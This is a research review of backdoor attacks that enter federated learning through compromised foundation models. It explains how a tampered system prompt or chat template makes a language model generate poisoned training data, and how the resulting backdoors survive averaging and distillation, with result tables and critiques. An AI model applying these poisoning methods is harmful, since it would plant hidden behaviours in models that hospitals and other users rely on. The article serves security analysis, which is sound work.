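# Backdoors carried by foundation models into heterogeneous federated learning

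## Federated learning, foundation models and backdoors: the background

Federated learning trains one model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing over their data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes or the trained copy's predictions. The server combines these contributions and returns the result. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. Later proposals extend the method to hospitals, insurers and drug companies, which cannot easily share their records.

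Federated learning increasingly starts with a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Clients may fine-tune it, or the server may use it to generate artificial training data for a smaller model. Either way, a fault in the foundation model can reach every client at once. One such fault is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern.

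Three papers with overlapping authorship began the study of this danger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) poisoned the synthetic data that a server uses to train the clients' starting model (*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*). Li, Wu and Wang (2023) extended the attack to clients whose models differ (*Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*). Li, Wu and Wang (2024) combined the two attack routes and tested existing defences against them (*Foundation Models in Federated Learning*).

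### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging, works in rounds. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains its copy for a few passes over its own data and returns the new weights, the numbers that fix how the model behaves. The server then averages what comes back, counting each client in proportion to its number of training examples, n:

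w_new = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Suppose the model has a single weight, currently 1.0. Client A has 100 examples and moves the weight to 1.2; client B has 300 and moves it to 0.8; client C has 600 and moves it to 1.5. The new weight is (120 + 240 + 900) / 1,000 = 1.26, and all three clients start the next round from there. With a real model, the server repeats this calculation for each of the millions or billions of weights.

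Nobody checks the example counts that clients report. If client A claimed 9,100 examples, its share of the average would rise from 10 to 91 percent, and the new weight would be 1.21. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences in federated learning, therefore gives every client an equal share, which yields 1.17 in this example. Other studies still weight clients by their example counts, so two papers reporting results for federated averaging may have run different algorithms.

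Averaging the clients' models works only because they share a starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average of the two networks was far worse than either alone when they began from different random weights, but better than both when they began from the same ones. The server must therefore give every client the same starting model, which is why a poisoned one is so effective.

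Research papers distinguish two settings, cross-device and cross-silo, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) named and described. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or similar devices. There are a million or far more of them, and the server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 in each round. Most clients take part at most once, and 5 percent or more of those sampled drop out during the round. In cross-silo learning, there are between 2 and about 100 clients, typically organisations, which are almost always available and can join every round.

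The setting matters a great deal to an attacker who controls one client, because it affects how often that client takes part in training. In the first of the founding papers, the cross-device experiments sampled 15 of 100 clients in each of 50 rounds, so a single dishonest client could expect to take part in seven or eight rounds. In the cross-silo experiments, it was one of ten clients and took part in all 50. Real cross-device systems have far more than 100 clients, so one dishonest phone would have almost no influence. The terms are also now used more loosely. *SDFLoRA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as cross-device a simulation with eight clients that all take part in every round, which is cross-silo by the older definitions.

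### Clients with different data

Clients rarely hold similar data. One hospital may treat mostly children, for example, and another mostly cancer patients. This is called data heterogeneity, and the data are called non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. Heterogeneity slows training and makes the resulting model worse, because the updates being averaged conflict with one another.

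Most experiments split a single public dataset among clients, so researchers have to create the differences between clients themselves. They usually do this with the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. For each client, the experimenter draws a list, say 70 percent cats, 25 percent ships and 5 percent everything else, and assigns examples to match. A parameter, usually written α, sets how uneven the lists are. All clients end up with the same mix as α grows very large, and each holds a single class as α approaches zero. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) explored a wide range of α values.

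Hsu and colleagues tested federated learning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients holding 500 images each. In the settings where data was most skewed across clients, plain federated averaging reached 30.1 percent accuracy. Changing the server's update rule to carry over part of the updates from earlier rounds raised this to 76.9 percent, compared with 86.0 percent for a baseline trained on pooled data.

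Values of α are hard to compare across papers. Dao and colleagues found 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in different studies of backdoors, and the 2024 founding paper used 0.1 for images and 0.3 for text. The notation also varies. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so each of ten equally common classes receives a tenth of it, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full α. The 2026 paper describes 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, but in the same ten-class case this would be 5 in Hsu and colleagues' notation. Readers therefore need both the value and the formula to interpret a result labelled "non-IID". Some datasets avoid the problem because they are already divided by person, such as the handwriting sorted by writer and the Reddit posts sorted by user in BackFed.

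### Clients with different models

Clients may also want different models, a situation known as model heterogeneity. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) motivates it with two business examples. Medical institutions may each need a model built to their own specifications and may not want to reveal its design, and a company that supplies customer-service chatbots may run a separate model for each of dozens of customers.

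Federated averaging then fails because the clients' layers can differ in size. If one client's layer has 2 by 3 weights and another's has 2 by 4, two of the larger layer's eight weights have no counterpart to average with. Trimming the larger layer would not help much, because weights in the same position may not have the same function in both models. The earlier experiment with the two digit-readers showed how badly such an average can turn out.

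Predictions can be averaged even when clients' models have different architectures, because any two models that sort pictures into the same ten classes produce ten scores per picture. In FedMD, every client scores the examples in a public dataset. The server averages the scores, and each client trains its own model to match the average, a technique called distillation. If three clients give a photograph scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for "cat", all three train towards 0.6. The public dataset needs to resemble the private data. If no such dataset exists, a foundation model can generate one.

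Some systems combine weight averaging with distillation. In the 2024 founding paper, the server first averages weights within each group of clients that share an architecture, then uses distillation across the groups. The architectures differed modestly, because every client had the same basic network with one to three extra layers of varying width near the output.

### LoRA adapters and their ranks

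Foundation models are hard to train in federated learning because of their size. In *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured the memory needed to fine-tune all seven billion weights of the language model LLaMA2-7B at about 52 gigabytes. Phones and other small devices typically have 4 to 12 gigabytes free. Sending all the weights back and forth every round is also impractical.

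Most federated projects with large language models get round this with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Fine-tuning with LoRA leaves a weight matrix W untouched and learns a small correction to it:

W' = W + sBA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small, often between 4 and 16. Only A and B change during training. B starts at zero, so W' initially equals W. The scaling factor s is a constant divided by r in the original version. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA at rank 4 shrank the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A and B together form the LoRA adapter, which is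 all a client needs to send in federated learning. Training leaves W, including any backdoor in it, exactly as the client received it.

Adapters bring back a milder form of model heterogeneity. A client with a weak machine can train only a small-rank adapter, so experimenters assign ranks according to clients' resources. Shen and colleagues gave their eight clients ranks of 4, 4, 8, 8, 8, 8, 16 and 16. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) keeps the average rank at or below half the maximum, on the assumption that most clients have limited resources.

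The server cannot average a matrix B that has 4 columns with one that has 16, but it can average the products BA, which always have the shape of W. It should average the products even when the ranks match, because averaging the A's and B's separately mixes one client's A with another's B, as Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedHL*. To see this with single numbers in place of matrices, suppose the first client holds B = 2 and A = 1 and the second holds B = 4 and A = 3. Their updates are 2 and 12, which average to 7, but averaging the factors first gives 3 × 2 = 6.

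Sending the averaged update back to clients as adapters causes more trouble. The server splits the update into components ordered by size and gives each client as many of the largest as its rank allows, so a client of rank 4 starts the next round from a coarser copy of the average than a client of rank 16. Peng and colleagues show that the resulting errors can build up from round to round. Qiao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Align Before Aggregation*, measured a related effect with eight clients fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B. On a scale where 1 means that a client's adapter works in the same directions as the shared one, scores fell as the ranks became more unequal, and many dropped below 0.5. These clients were all honest, so a defence that treats an odd-looking update as a sign of an attack has to allow for differences caused by unequal ranks.

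### Federated fine-tuning in 2026

Current experiments mostly fine-tune language models of one to thirteen billion parameters with LoRA. *AlignFed* (2026) used Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B with 50 clients, a Dirichlet value of 0.5 and at most 50 megabytes sent from client to server per round. *FLAME* (2026) used 8 to 12 clients, a LoRA rank of 8 throughout and only ten rounds.

Clients may also hold compressed copies of the server's model, as in *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026), where the server had the full LLaMA-2-7B. The paper's method averaged 71.0 percent accuracy over nine benchmarks when the clients' data were alike and 68.2 percent when they were not, and it beat plain averaging of LoRA adapters in both cases.

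Federated fine-tuning seems to work well enough to be worth attacking. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (Sherpa.ai, 2026) compared it with pooled training on medical and financial questions. The federated models came close to those trained on pooled data and beat those that a single institution trained alone. Sherpa.ai ran the comparison on its own commercial platform, but Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that training alone lowers performance by up to 7 percent on a broad test of knowledge.

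Security research has not kept up with these model sizes. Dao and colleagues limited BackFed to models with fewer than 20 million parameters, reasoning that clients have few resources. That assumption was reasonable for federated learning on phones, but the models in the experiments just described are at least fifty times larger.

### What a backdoor is and how to measure one

A packing plant might, for example, use a camera and a model to sort apples from pears. Someone tampers with the training pictures so that some apples carry a small blue sticker and are labelled "pear". The finished model sorts ordinary fruit correctly but calls any apple with a blue sticker a pear. The sticker is the trigger and "pear" is the target class. In models that write text, the target can be a chosen sentence or way of answering instead of a class.

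Such a model is tested for clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. If it sorts 940 of 1,000 ordinary fruits correctly, its clean accuracy is 94 percent. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. If 184 of 200 apples with the sticker are classified as pears, the attack success rate is 92 percent. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and clean accuracy no lower than an untampered model's, so that the plant's managers see nothing wrong when they test the model on ordinary fruit.

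An attack success rate means little without the same figure for an unattacked model, since ordinary models make mistakes too. Li, Wang and colleagues measured both. In one cross-silo experiment that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the unattacked model already gave the attacker's target answer for 42 percent of the triggered reviews. With news articles in four classes, the figure was below 1 percent. A success rate of 60 percent would therefore be a weak result for the film reviews but a strong one for the news articles.

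### Where a backdoor can enter

There are four places in a federated system where someone can plant a backdoor, and they require different people to be dishonest.

| Entry point | Who must be dishonest | Who can be entirely honest |
|---|---|---|
| Data that the foundation model generates | Someone able to slip instructions into the model's prompt | The server's operator and every client |
| The foundation model's weights | Whoever trained, altered or republished the model | The server's operator and every client |
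| A client's data or update | At least one client | The server's operator, the model's publisher and the other clients |
| The server | Its operator, or an intruder in control of it | The model's publisher and every client |

Poisoning the generated data requires the least access. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, so an attacker can add a few samples and an instruction such as "end some of the reviews with this odd word and label those negative". The model then writes a dataset in which some examples carry the trigger and a false label. The server trains on this dataset or passes it to the clients, and the attacker does not need to do anything further.

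An attacker who poisons the weights builds the backdoor into the foundation model itself, either by training it on tampered examples before publication or by altering a copy and uploading it again. Anyone who downloads and fine-tunes the poisoned model starts with the backdoor in place, and the server and clients have no suspicious dataset to inspect.

The classic client attack is the oldest of the four in the federated literature. A dishonest client can add triggered, mislabelled examples to its own data and otherwise train as instructed, or it can tamper with its update directly. Direct tampering can let one client choose the shared model's weights. Suppose three clients count equally and training has settled, so the two honest clients return a weight of 1.0 unchanged. If the third client wants the shared weight to be 2.0, it can send 4.0, since (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. An update that large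 is easy to spot, and most defences in federated learning use robust aggregation, meaning server rules that discard, clip or down-weight unusual updates. In BackFed's standard test, the attacker controls 10 percent of the clients.

Such defences assume an honest server, as Dao and colleagues state explicitly. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that clients must place "some trust" in the server. A dishonest server can change the model after averaging and send clients any model at all. Rules for filtering client updates can't prevent this, because the server itself applies them.

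The three founding papers studied only the first entry point, generated data. GPT-4 produced the texts, or the prompts for the image generator Dall-E, and the clients trained much smaller models on the results (DistilBERT for text and ResNet-18 for images). Li, Wang and colleagues describe this as an attack from the server's side, but the server follows the protocol and its operator is unaware of the attack. The papers include client attacks for comparison, but they do not study dishonest servers or poisoned weights. The 2024 paper explicitly rules out attacker access to the language model's parameters, and no client fine-tunes the foundation model in any of the three. In most federated projects with language models, clients now do fine-tune the foundation model, but the evidence on what happens when the model they download is poisoned comes mostly from experiments without federation.

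## A poisoned starting model in ordinary federated learning

Li, Wang and colleagues presented the first study of a compromised foundation model in federated learning at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. In their setup, all clients train the same small model, and the server averages their weights as usual. The backdoor enters before the first round, when the server trains the starting model on artificial data.

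The server's procedure comes from *GPT-FL*, a method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) designed for clients with too little data. The server collects the clients' class names, has a language model expand each name into descriptions, and feeds these to an image or sound generator. It trains a small model on the generated data and sends it to the clients, who fine-tune it on their private data. Server operators have good reason to start this way, because it can improve accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, GPT-FL reached 82.2 percent accuracy, against 71.2 percent for plain federated averaging. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, it reached 70.6 percent against 30.3.

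### Compromising the generator

In the threat model of Li, Wang and colleagues, the server's operator obtains a language model from an open source after an attacker has tampered with its system prompt, the text that a model receives before every request. The added text makes the model add the trigger and a false label to some of the training data that the server requests, without changing the model's weights. The same method works for images because the language model writes the descriptions that the image generator uses. It can add an extra object to some descriptions and label them with the wrong class.

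The experiments differed from this scenario because they used GPT-4, which OpenAI does not offer for download, and the researchers inserted the system prompt themselves. They did not show how a malicious prompt would come with a downloaded model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes one way. Open-weight models come with a chat template, a small program that formats each request before the model processes it, and an attacker can publish a model with a template altered to add hidden instructions. Across eighteen models, such templates cut average factual accuracy from 90 to 15 percent when a trigger phrase was present, with no measurable change on ordinary requests. Those tests involved false answers and malicious links, so nobody has yet shown that this method works for poisoning training data.

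The attacker also needs to know or guess what data the server will request, because the instructions specify a trigger and a class for a particular task. The group's 2024 follow-up paper deals with this by assuming the attacker has access to the server's queries.

Poisoning the generator's own training data would be a less reliable way to get the same result. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on poisoned examples, then generated a synthetic dataset from their answers to ordinary queries. Less than 0.1 percent of that dataset contained the poison, because ordinary queries rarely touch the narrow topics or triggers to which a poisoned model reacts. The paper also presents an attack that does spread through synthetic data, so this obstacle can be overcome. Instructions in the context avoid it because they apply to every request.

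### The experiments

GPT-4 wrote film reviews resembling those in SST-2, which are positive or negative, and news items resembling those in AG-News, which cover four topics. Dall-E produced pictures resembling CIFAR-10. Each synthetic dataset had 10,000 examples. The server trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, on the texts and ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the pictures. Clients then fine-tuned these models on the real datasets for 50 rounds. Each round involved either 15 clients sampled from a pool of 100 or every client in a pool of 10.

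The trigger was a meaningless word at the end of a film review, an unrelated sentence at the end of a news item, or a tennis ball in a picture of a dog. The triggered texts came from every class except the target, while the triggered pictures were all of dogs and were labeled "cat". The paper gives the poisoned share as 20 percent, or 2,000 examples per dataset, but the instructions printed in its appendix specify 10 percent, so the actual share is uncertain.

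Li, Wang and colleagues compared the poisoned start with two baselines that began from the same synthetic data without the triggered examples. In the first, nobody attacked, and in the second, a single client poisoned its own training data but otherwise followed the rules. The second is a mild form of the classic client attack because the client, unlike the one in the group's 2024 paper, did not enlarge its update.

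The table gives attack success rates in percent. The last column subtracts the rate without an attack from the rate with a poisoned start.

| Dataset and setting | Client data | No attack | One dishonest client | Poisoned start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, cross-device | IID | 1.15 | 7.53 | 93.76 | 92.61 |
| AG-News, cross-device | non-IID | 2.26 | 7.22 | 96.09 | 93.83 |
| AG-News, cross-silo | IID | 0.73 | 98.92 | 95.57 | 94.84 |
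| AG-News, cross-silo | non-IID | 1.43 | 98.54 | 98.98 | 97.55 |
| SST-2, cross-device | IID | 22.29 | 65.76 | 99.77 | 77.48 |
| SST-2, cross-device | non-IID | 11.03 | 63.74 | 99.54 | 88.51 |
| SST-2, cross-silo | IID | 42.11 | 100.00 | 99.77 | 57.66 |
| SST-2, cross-silo | non-IID | 25.45 | 100.00 | 99.77 | 74.32 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-device | IID | 8.13 | 5.95 | 74.43 | 66.30 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-device | non-IID | 0.59 | 10.80 | 78.59 | 78.00 |

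The gap between the two attacks is widest on AG-News in the cross-device setting, where the poisoned starting model succeeded on 93.76 percent of triggered inputs and the dishonest client on 7.53 percent. The poisoned model reached all 100 clients before training began. The dishonest client missed most rounds, and when it did take part, at least fourteen honest clients diluted its update.

With only ten clients, this advantage disappeared. The dishonest client did better in three of the four cross-silo comparisons and was less than half a point behind in the fourth. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one dishonest member is therefore as dangerous as a compromised generator. The generator is more useful to an attacker when there are many clients, and it doesn't require the attacker to control any of them.

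Differences between the clients' data gave no protection. The non-IID split raised the attack's success rate by about 2 to 4 points on AG-News and CIFAR-10 and barely changed it on SST-2. All clients in these experiments had the same architecture. Li, Wu and Wang later extended the threat model to clients with different architectures.

Clean accuracy on text stayed within about 1.2 points of the unattacked model's. On images, it fell by 3.8 points with IID data and 4.4 with non-IID data, enough for a careful operator to notice. The classic attack lowered accuracy by a similar amount while planting almost no backdoor, so part of the loss may be chance variation between runs.

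The poisoned starting model was also less successful on images, at 74 to 79 percent. The paper attributes this to the use of a single source class, arguing that a model that sees the trigger only on dogs learns a less robust association than one that sees it on many classes. That is plausible, but the paper did not test images with several source classes. A 2024 paper by the same authors did, and reported higher success, but it also used a different trigger and returned to the poisoned data in every round, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

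The 2023 paper also says the attack can evade existing federated defences, but it tests none of them. It argues that honest clients training on clean data send no unusual updates for such defences to catch.

### Subtracting the clean model's mistakes

The last column of the table matters most for SST-2, because the unattacked model already classified 42.11 percent of the triggered positive reviews as negative in the cross-silo setting with IID data.

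The number of classes explains some of this. With two classes, any mistake on a positive review counts as a success for the attacker, whereas a misclassified news item can end up in a class the attacker did not choose. But the model classified 90.71 percent of clean reviews correctly, so even if all its errors had been on positive reviews, and these made up half the test set, it would have misclassified only about 19 percent of them. The meaningless word itself must have pushed many reviews towards "negative", even though the model was never trained on it with a false label, and the paper does not explain this effect.

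The figure is high by the standards of other work. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, on clean SST-2 data. An ordinary inserted trigger produced the target label 8.92 percent of the time. Subtler triggers, which rewrite the whole sentence, did far more without any backdoor: 25.46 percent for a particular grammatical structure and 79.45 percent for a poetic style. Some of the rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and others had actually changed their meaning, so that the "wrong" label was now right. The authors therefore propose measuring the attack success rate difference:

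ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model)|

Applying this to the 2023 results leaves the AG-News figures almost unchanged but cuts the SST-2 cross-silo figure from 99.77 to 57.66. The dishonest client achieved nothing on CIFAR-10 with IID data, where its success rate of 5.95 percent was below the unattacked model's 8.13 percent. The absolute value in the formula would hide this failure by turning the negative difference into a small positive score.

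Subtracting the clean figure can understate an attack's strength when that figure is high. On SST-2, 42.11 percent of reviews flip without a backdoor, so a perfect backdoor can add only 57.89 points. The poisoned start added 57.66, so the backdoor evidently worked. But SST-2 leaves too little room above the baseline to separate a strong attack from a moderate one, which makes AG-News the better evidence.

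### Does quick convergence protect the backdoor?

Li, Wang and colleagues expect a backdoor in the starting model to outlast federated training, although they accept that fine-tuning on clean data should gradually remove it, since nothing in that data reinforces it. They argue that the starting model has already learned from data resembling the clients', so training converges within a few rounds, before the backdoor has faded much.

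Zhang and colleagues provide some support for the first half of the argument. They measured how far clients' updates, Δᵢ, disagree, using a ratio called gradient diversity:

(sum of ‖Δᵢ‖²) / ‖sum of Δᵢ‖²

The ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 for two updates of length 1 that point the same way, and 2/2 = 1 for two at right angles. It grows without limit as the updates come closer to cancelling out. In training on spoken commands, the ratio was lower at first for a model trained on synthetic data than for one with random weights, which suggests that the clients' updates pointed in more similar directions.

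How much training is left for the clients depends on the generator, though. In the same study, federated fine-tuning raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.7 to 81.4 percent, but it raised the score on spoken commands from 26.2 to 81.9, because the synthetic speech was a poor substitute for real speech. A backdoor planted through a weak generator would have to survive much more training.

The 2023 experiments do not test the second half of the argument. No experiment compared a starting model that converged quickly with one that converged slowly, and training continued for 50 rounds whether or not the model had converged. Early stopping therefore cannot explain why attack success on text dropped only slightly over those rounds.

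A better explanation may be that the clients hardly moved the weights. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned backdoored image models on clean data and tested points along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. For three of the four attacks they tried, the backdoor still worked at the new weights. Moving the weights further in the same direction sharply reduced attack success and barely changed clean accuracy. Their explanation assumes that the poisoned model's error on the attacker's examples is at a minimum. Near that minimum, the error rises roughly with the square of the distance moved, so moving twice as far weakens the backdoor about four times as much. A good starting model would then protect a backdoor by leaving the clients little to learn, however many rounds they train. Ordinary fine-tuning did remove the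 simplest of the four attacks, which uses a fixed pattern as its trigger, as the 2023 text experiments did.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how far the weights move. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned poisoned BERT models on clean SST-2 data, with meaningless words as triggers. Ordinary backdoors survived at a learning rate of 0.00002. At 0.0001 they almost vanished, with attack success of 12.0 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for a clean model. The clients training DistilBERT in the 2023 study used 0.00001, a tenth of the rate that nearly removed the backdoors from BERT. That study did not vary the learning rate, so its text results may depend on a low rate that another operator would not choose.

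Research on image models has produced similar results. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) proved for a simplified class of models that enough clean fine-tuning always removes a backdoor planted once. In their experiments with real networks, larger steps helped far more than extra passes over the data. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92 to 60 percent. A schedule that raised the rate and then lowered it again usually removed them in a single update and kept accuracy at 91 percent. Backdoors also faded faster when the new data differed more from the old. Clients whose data differ from the generator's might therefore erase a backdoor sooner, although the non-IID results of 2023 show no sign of this.

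In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), image models gradually stopped responding to their triggers over 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.001. The ResNet-18 clients in the 2023 paper used the same rate, so a similar gradual loss may account for part of the weaker image result. The 2023 paper plots attack success by round only for text, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

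Backdoors also fade in larger language models and over longer federated training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary backdoor fell from 100 to 70 percent after clean fine-tuning on SST-2, but one designed to persist did not fall at all. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), ordinary backdoors declined gradually once only honest clients remained. The most direct evidence against relying on quick convergence comes from the founding group's own later paper, from 2024, in which a backdoor planted only in the starting model faded to about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 by the end of training.

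## A poisoned public dataset shared by clients with different models

A poisoned starting model exposes clients to the backdoor once, and later rounds of honest training can gradually remove it. But clients with different architectures exchange knowledge through a public dataset in every round, so any poison in it reaches them repeatedly. Li and colleagues tested this route in the second of the three founding papers, with an attack they call Fed-EBD. They posted the paper in late 2023, and it appeared at the data-mining conference PAKDD in 2024.

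### How FedMD works

Fed-EBD attacks FedMD, the method in which clients average their predictions instead of their weights. Li and Wang designed it to run as follows:

1. Each client trains its own model on the public dataset, which has labels, until the model stops improving. It then trains on its private data.
2. Each client scores a set of public examples and sends the scores to the server.
3. The server averages the scores into consensus scores and sends these back.
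4. Each client trains its model to match the consensus scores, which is the distillation step.
5. Each client trains on its private data again for a few passes, and the next round begins at step 2.

In the original experiments, ten clients with as few as three private examples per class gained about 20 percent in accuracy over what they could reach alone. For N clients, the consensus on a public example x is

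ẑ(x) = (z₁(x) + z₂(x) + … + z_N(x)) / N

where zᵢ(x) lists client i's scores for x, one per class. These scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model produces before turning them into probabilities. A function called softmax does the conversion by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one. Write pᵢ for client i's probabilities and p̂ for those of the consensus. The loss in step 4 is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the public examples:

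KL(pᵢ ‖ p̂) = Σ pᵢ(c) · log(pᵢ(c) / p̂(c)), summing over the classes c

It is zero when the client agrees exactly with the consensus and grows as the two diverge. This step does not use the public examples' labels.

### Where the poison enters

In Fed-EBD, a language model with a malicious system prompt generates the public dataset, as in the group's first study. Some examples contain a trigger and are labelled as the target class. In step 1, every client trains on these mislabelled examples and learns the backdoor, as in an ordinary backdoor attack. Each round of distillation reuses the same examples, with the clients' averaged scores in place of the labels.

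Li and colleagues generated 10,000 examples for each task, with equal numbers in every class, and poisoned 20 percent of each class except the target. The poisoned share of the whole dataset therefore rises with the number of classes. It is 10 percent (1,000 examples) with two classes, 15 percent (1,500) with four, and 18 percent (1,800) with ten.

### How averaging preserves the backdoor

Suppose five clients classify film reviews, and one of the public examples is a positive review that ends with the trigger. To keep the sums short, let every client's logit for "positive" be 0, so that the logit for "negative", the target class, decides the answer. After pre-training, all five clients call this review negative. Private training then weakens the backdoor, more in some clients than in others:

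| Client | Logit for "negative" | Probability of "negative" | Loss against the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 2 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| D | 2 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| E | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Consensus | 1.8 | 0.86 | |

Client E has begun to lose the backdoor and now classifies the review correctly. But the consensus logit is (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 1) / 5 = 1.8, a firm "negative". E's loss is almost twenty times A's, so distillation pushes E, the only client with the right answer, hardest back towards the wrong one.

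Averaging the clients' logits spreads whatever remains of the backdoor evenly among them but does not add to it. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that each round of distillation further reinforces the backdoor, which the arithmetic does not support. If all five clients matched the consensus exactly, each would have a logit of 1.8, so the average would not change, and A and B would have a weaker backdoor than before. If private training had brought all five clients down to −1, the consensus would also be −1, and distillation would not restore the backdoor.

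### The experiments

The experiments used the same datasets and basic networks as the group's first study. In the cross-device setting, the server sampled five of 50 clients in each round. In the cross-silo setting, all five clients took part in every round. Training again lasted 50 rounds. The text triggers were of the same kind as before, but the image trigger was now a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the corner of a photograph.

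The square doesn't quite fit the threat model, in which the attacker controls only the language model's prompt. A written prompt can hardly make an image generator draw a square of exactly that size in a corner, so the researchers presumably stamped it onto finished pictures, which this attacker could not do. The image results show what a poisoned public dataset can do, but they are weak evidence that this attacker could produce one.

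The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over all clients. The last column again subtracts the rate without an attack.

| Dataset and setting | Client data | No attack | One dishonest client | Poisoned public dataset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, cross-device | IID | 32.61 | 0.13 | 98.06 | 65.45 |
| SST-2, cross-device | non-IID | 4.28 | 0.01 | 86.01 | 81.73 |
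| SST-2, cross-silo | IID | 19.05 | 83.06 | 73.02 | 53.97 |
| SST-2, cross-silo | non-IID | 6.04 | 74.10 | 63.92 | 57.88 |
| AG-News, cross-device | IID | 1.03 | 0.37 | 80.83 | 79.80 |
| AG-News, cross-device | non-IID | 0.09 | 0.31 | 72.22 | 72.13 |
| AG-News, cross-silo | IID | 0.86 | 80.29 | 61.13 | 60.27 |
| AG-News, cross-silo | non-IID | 2.05 | 41.85 | 19.82 | 17.77 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-device | IID | 2.83 | 2.81 | 79.39 | 76.56 |
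| CIFAR-10, cross-device | non-IID | 7.48 | 7.42 | 83.76 | 76.28 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-silo | IID | 2.26 | 18.98 | 79.52 | 77.26 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-silo | non-IID | 7.67 | 8.13 | 87.43 | 79.76 |

Li and colleagues describe their attack as effective across settings, with success rates that are relatively high "in most of the cases", which is fair as a count of results. The poisoned dataset worked well on photographs in every setting and on text in the cross-device setting. It did worse on text with only five clients, where an attack by a single dishonest client had a higher success rate in all four comparisons. On AG-News with non-IID data, for example, the poisoned dataset reached 19.82 percent and the dishonest client reached 41.85 percent.

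The paper gives only averages, so a hospital can't tell from them whether its own model is safe. An average of 19.82 percent over five clients could mean that one model kept the backdoor and four lost it, or that all five kept a little of it.

Differences between the clients' data lowered the raw success rate on text in every comparison, unlike in the group's first study. On SST-2, much of that drop came from the trigger's effect on unattacked models, and after subtracting this effect, the attack looks stronger on non-IID data than on IID data. On AG-News, where the trigger has almost no effect on unattacked models, the attack weakened by about 8 points in the cross-device setting and 43 in the cross-silo setting.

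Compared with the unattacked system, clean accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points on text and by 1.4 to 5.2 points on photographs. The highest success rate on photographs, 87.43 percent, came from a system that few operators would use, because it classified only 44 percent of ordinary pictures correctly even without an attack.

Li and colleagues ran every experiment with both different and identical client architectures, and in nine of the twelve resulting comparisons, the attack succeeded less often in the cross-silo setting than in the cross-device setting. If every round of distillation strengthened the backdoor, it should have been stronger in the cross-silo clients, which went through all 50 rounds, while a cross-device client could expect only about five. The cross-silo clients also did far more private training, and on more data each, which probably eroded the backdoor faster than the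 consensus could preserve it.

### Why the dishonest client failed in some settings and won in others

In FedMD, a dishonest client can influence the others only through its scores on public examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the scores don't show how its model responds to the trigger. Li and colleagues therefore helped their dishonest client by adding triggered examples with correct labels to the public dataset. The client also poisoned 20 percent of its private data.

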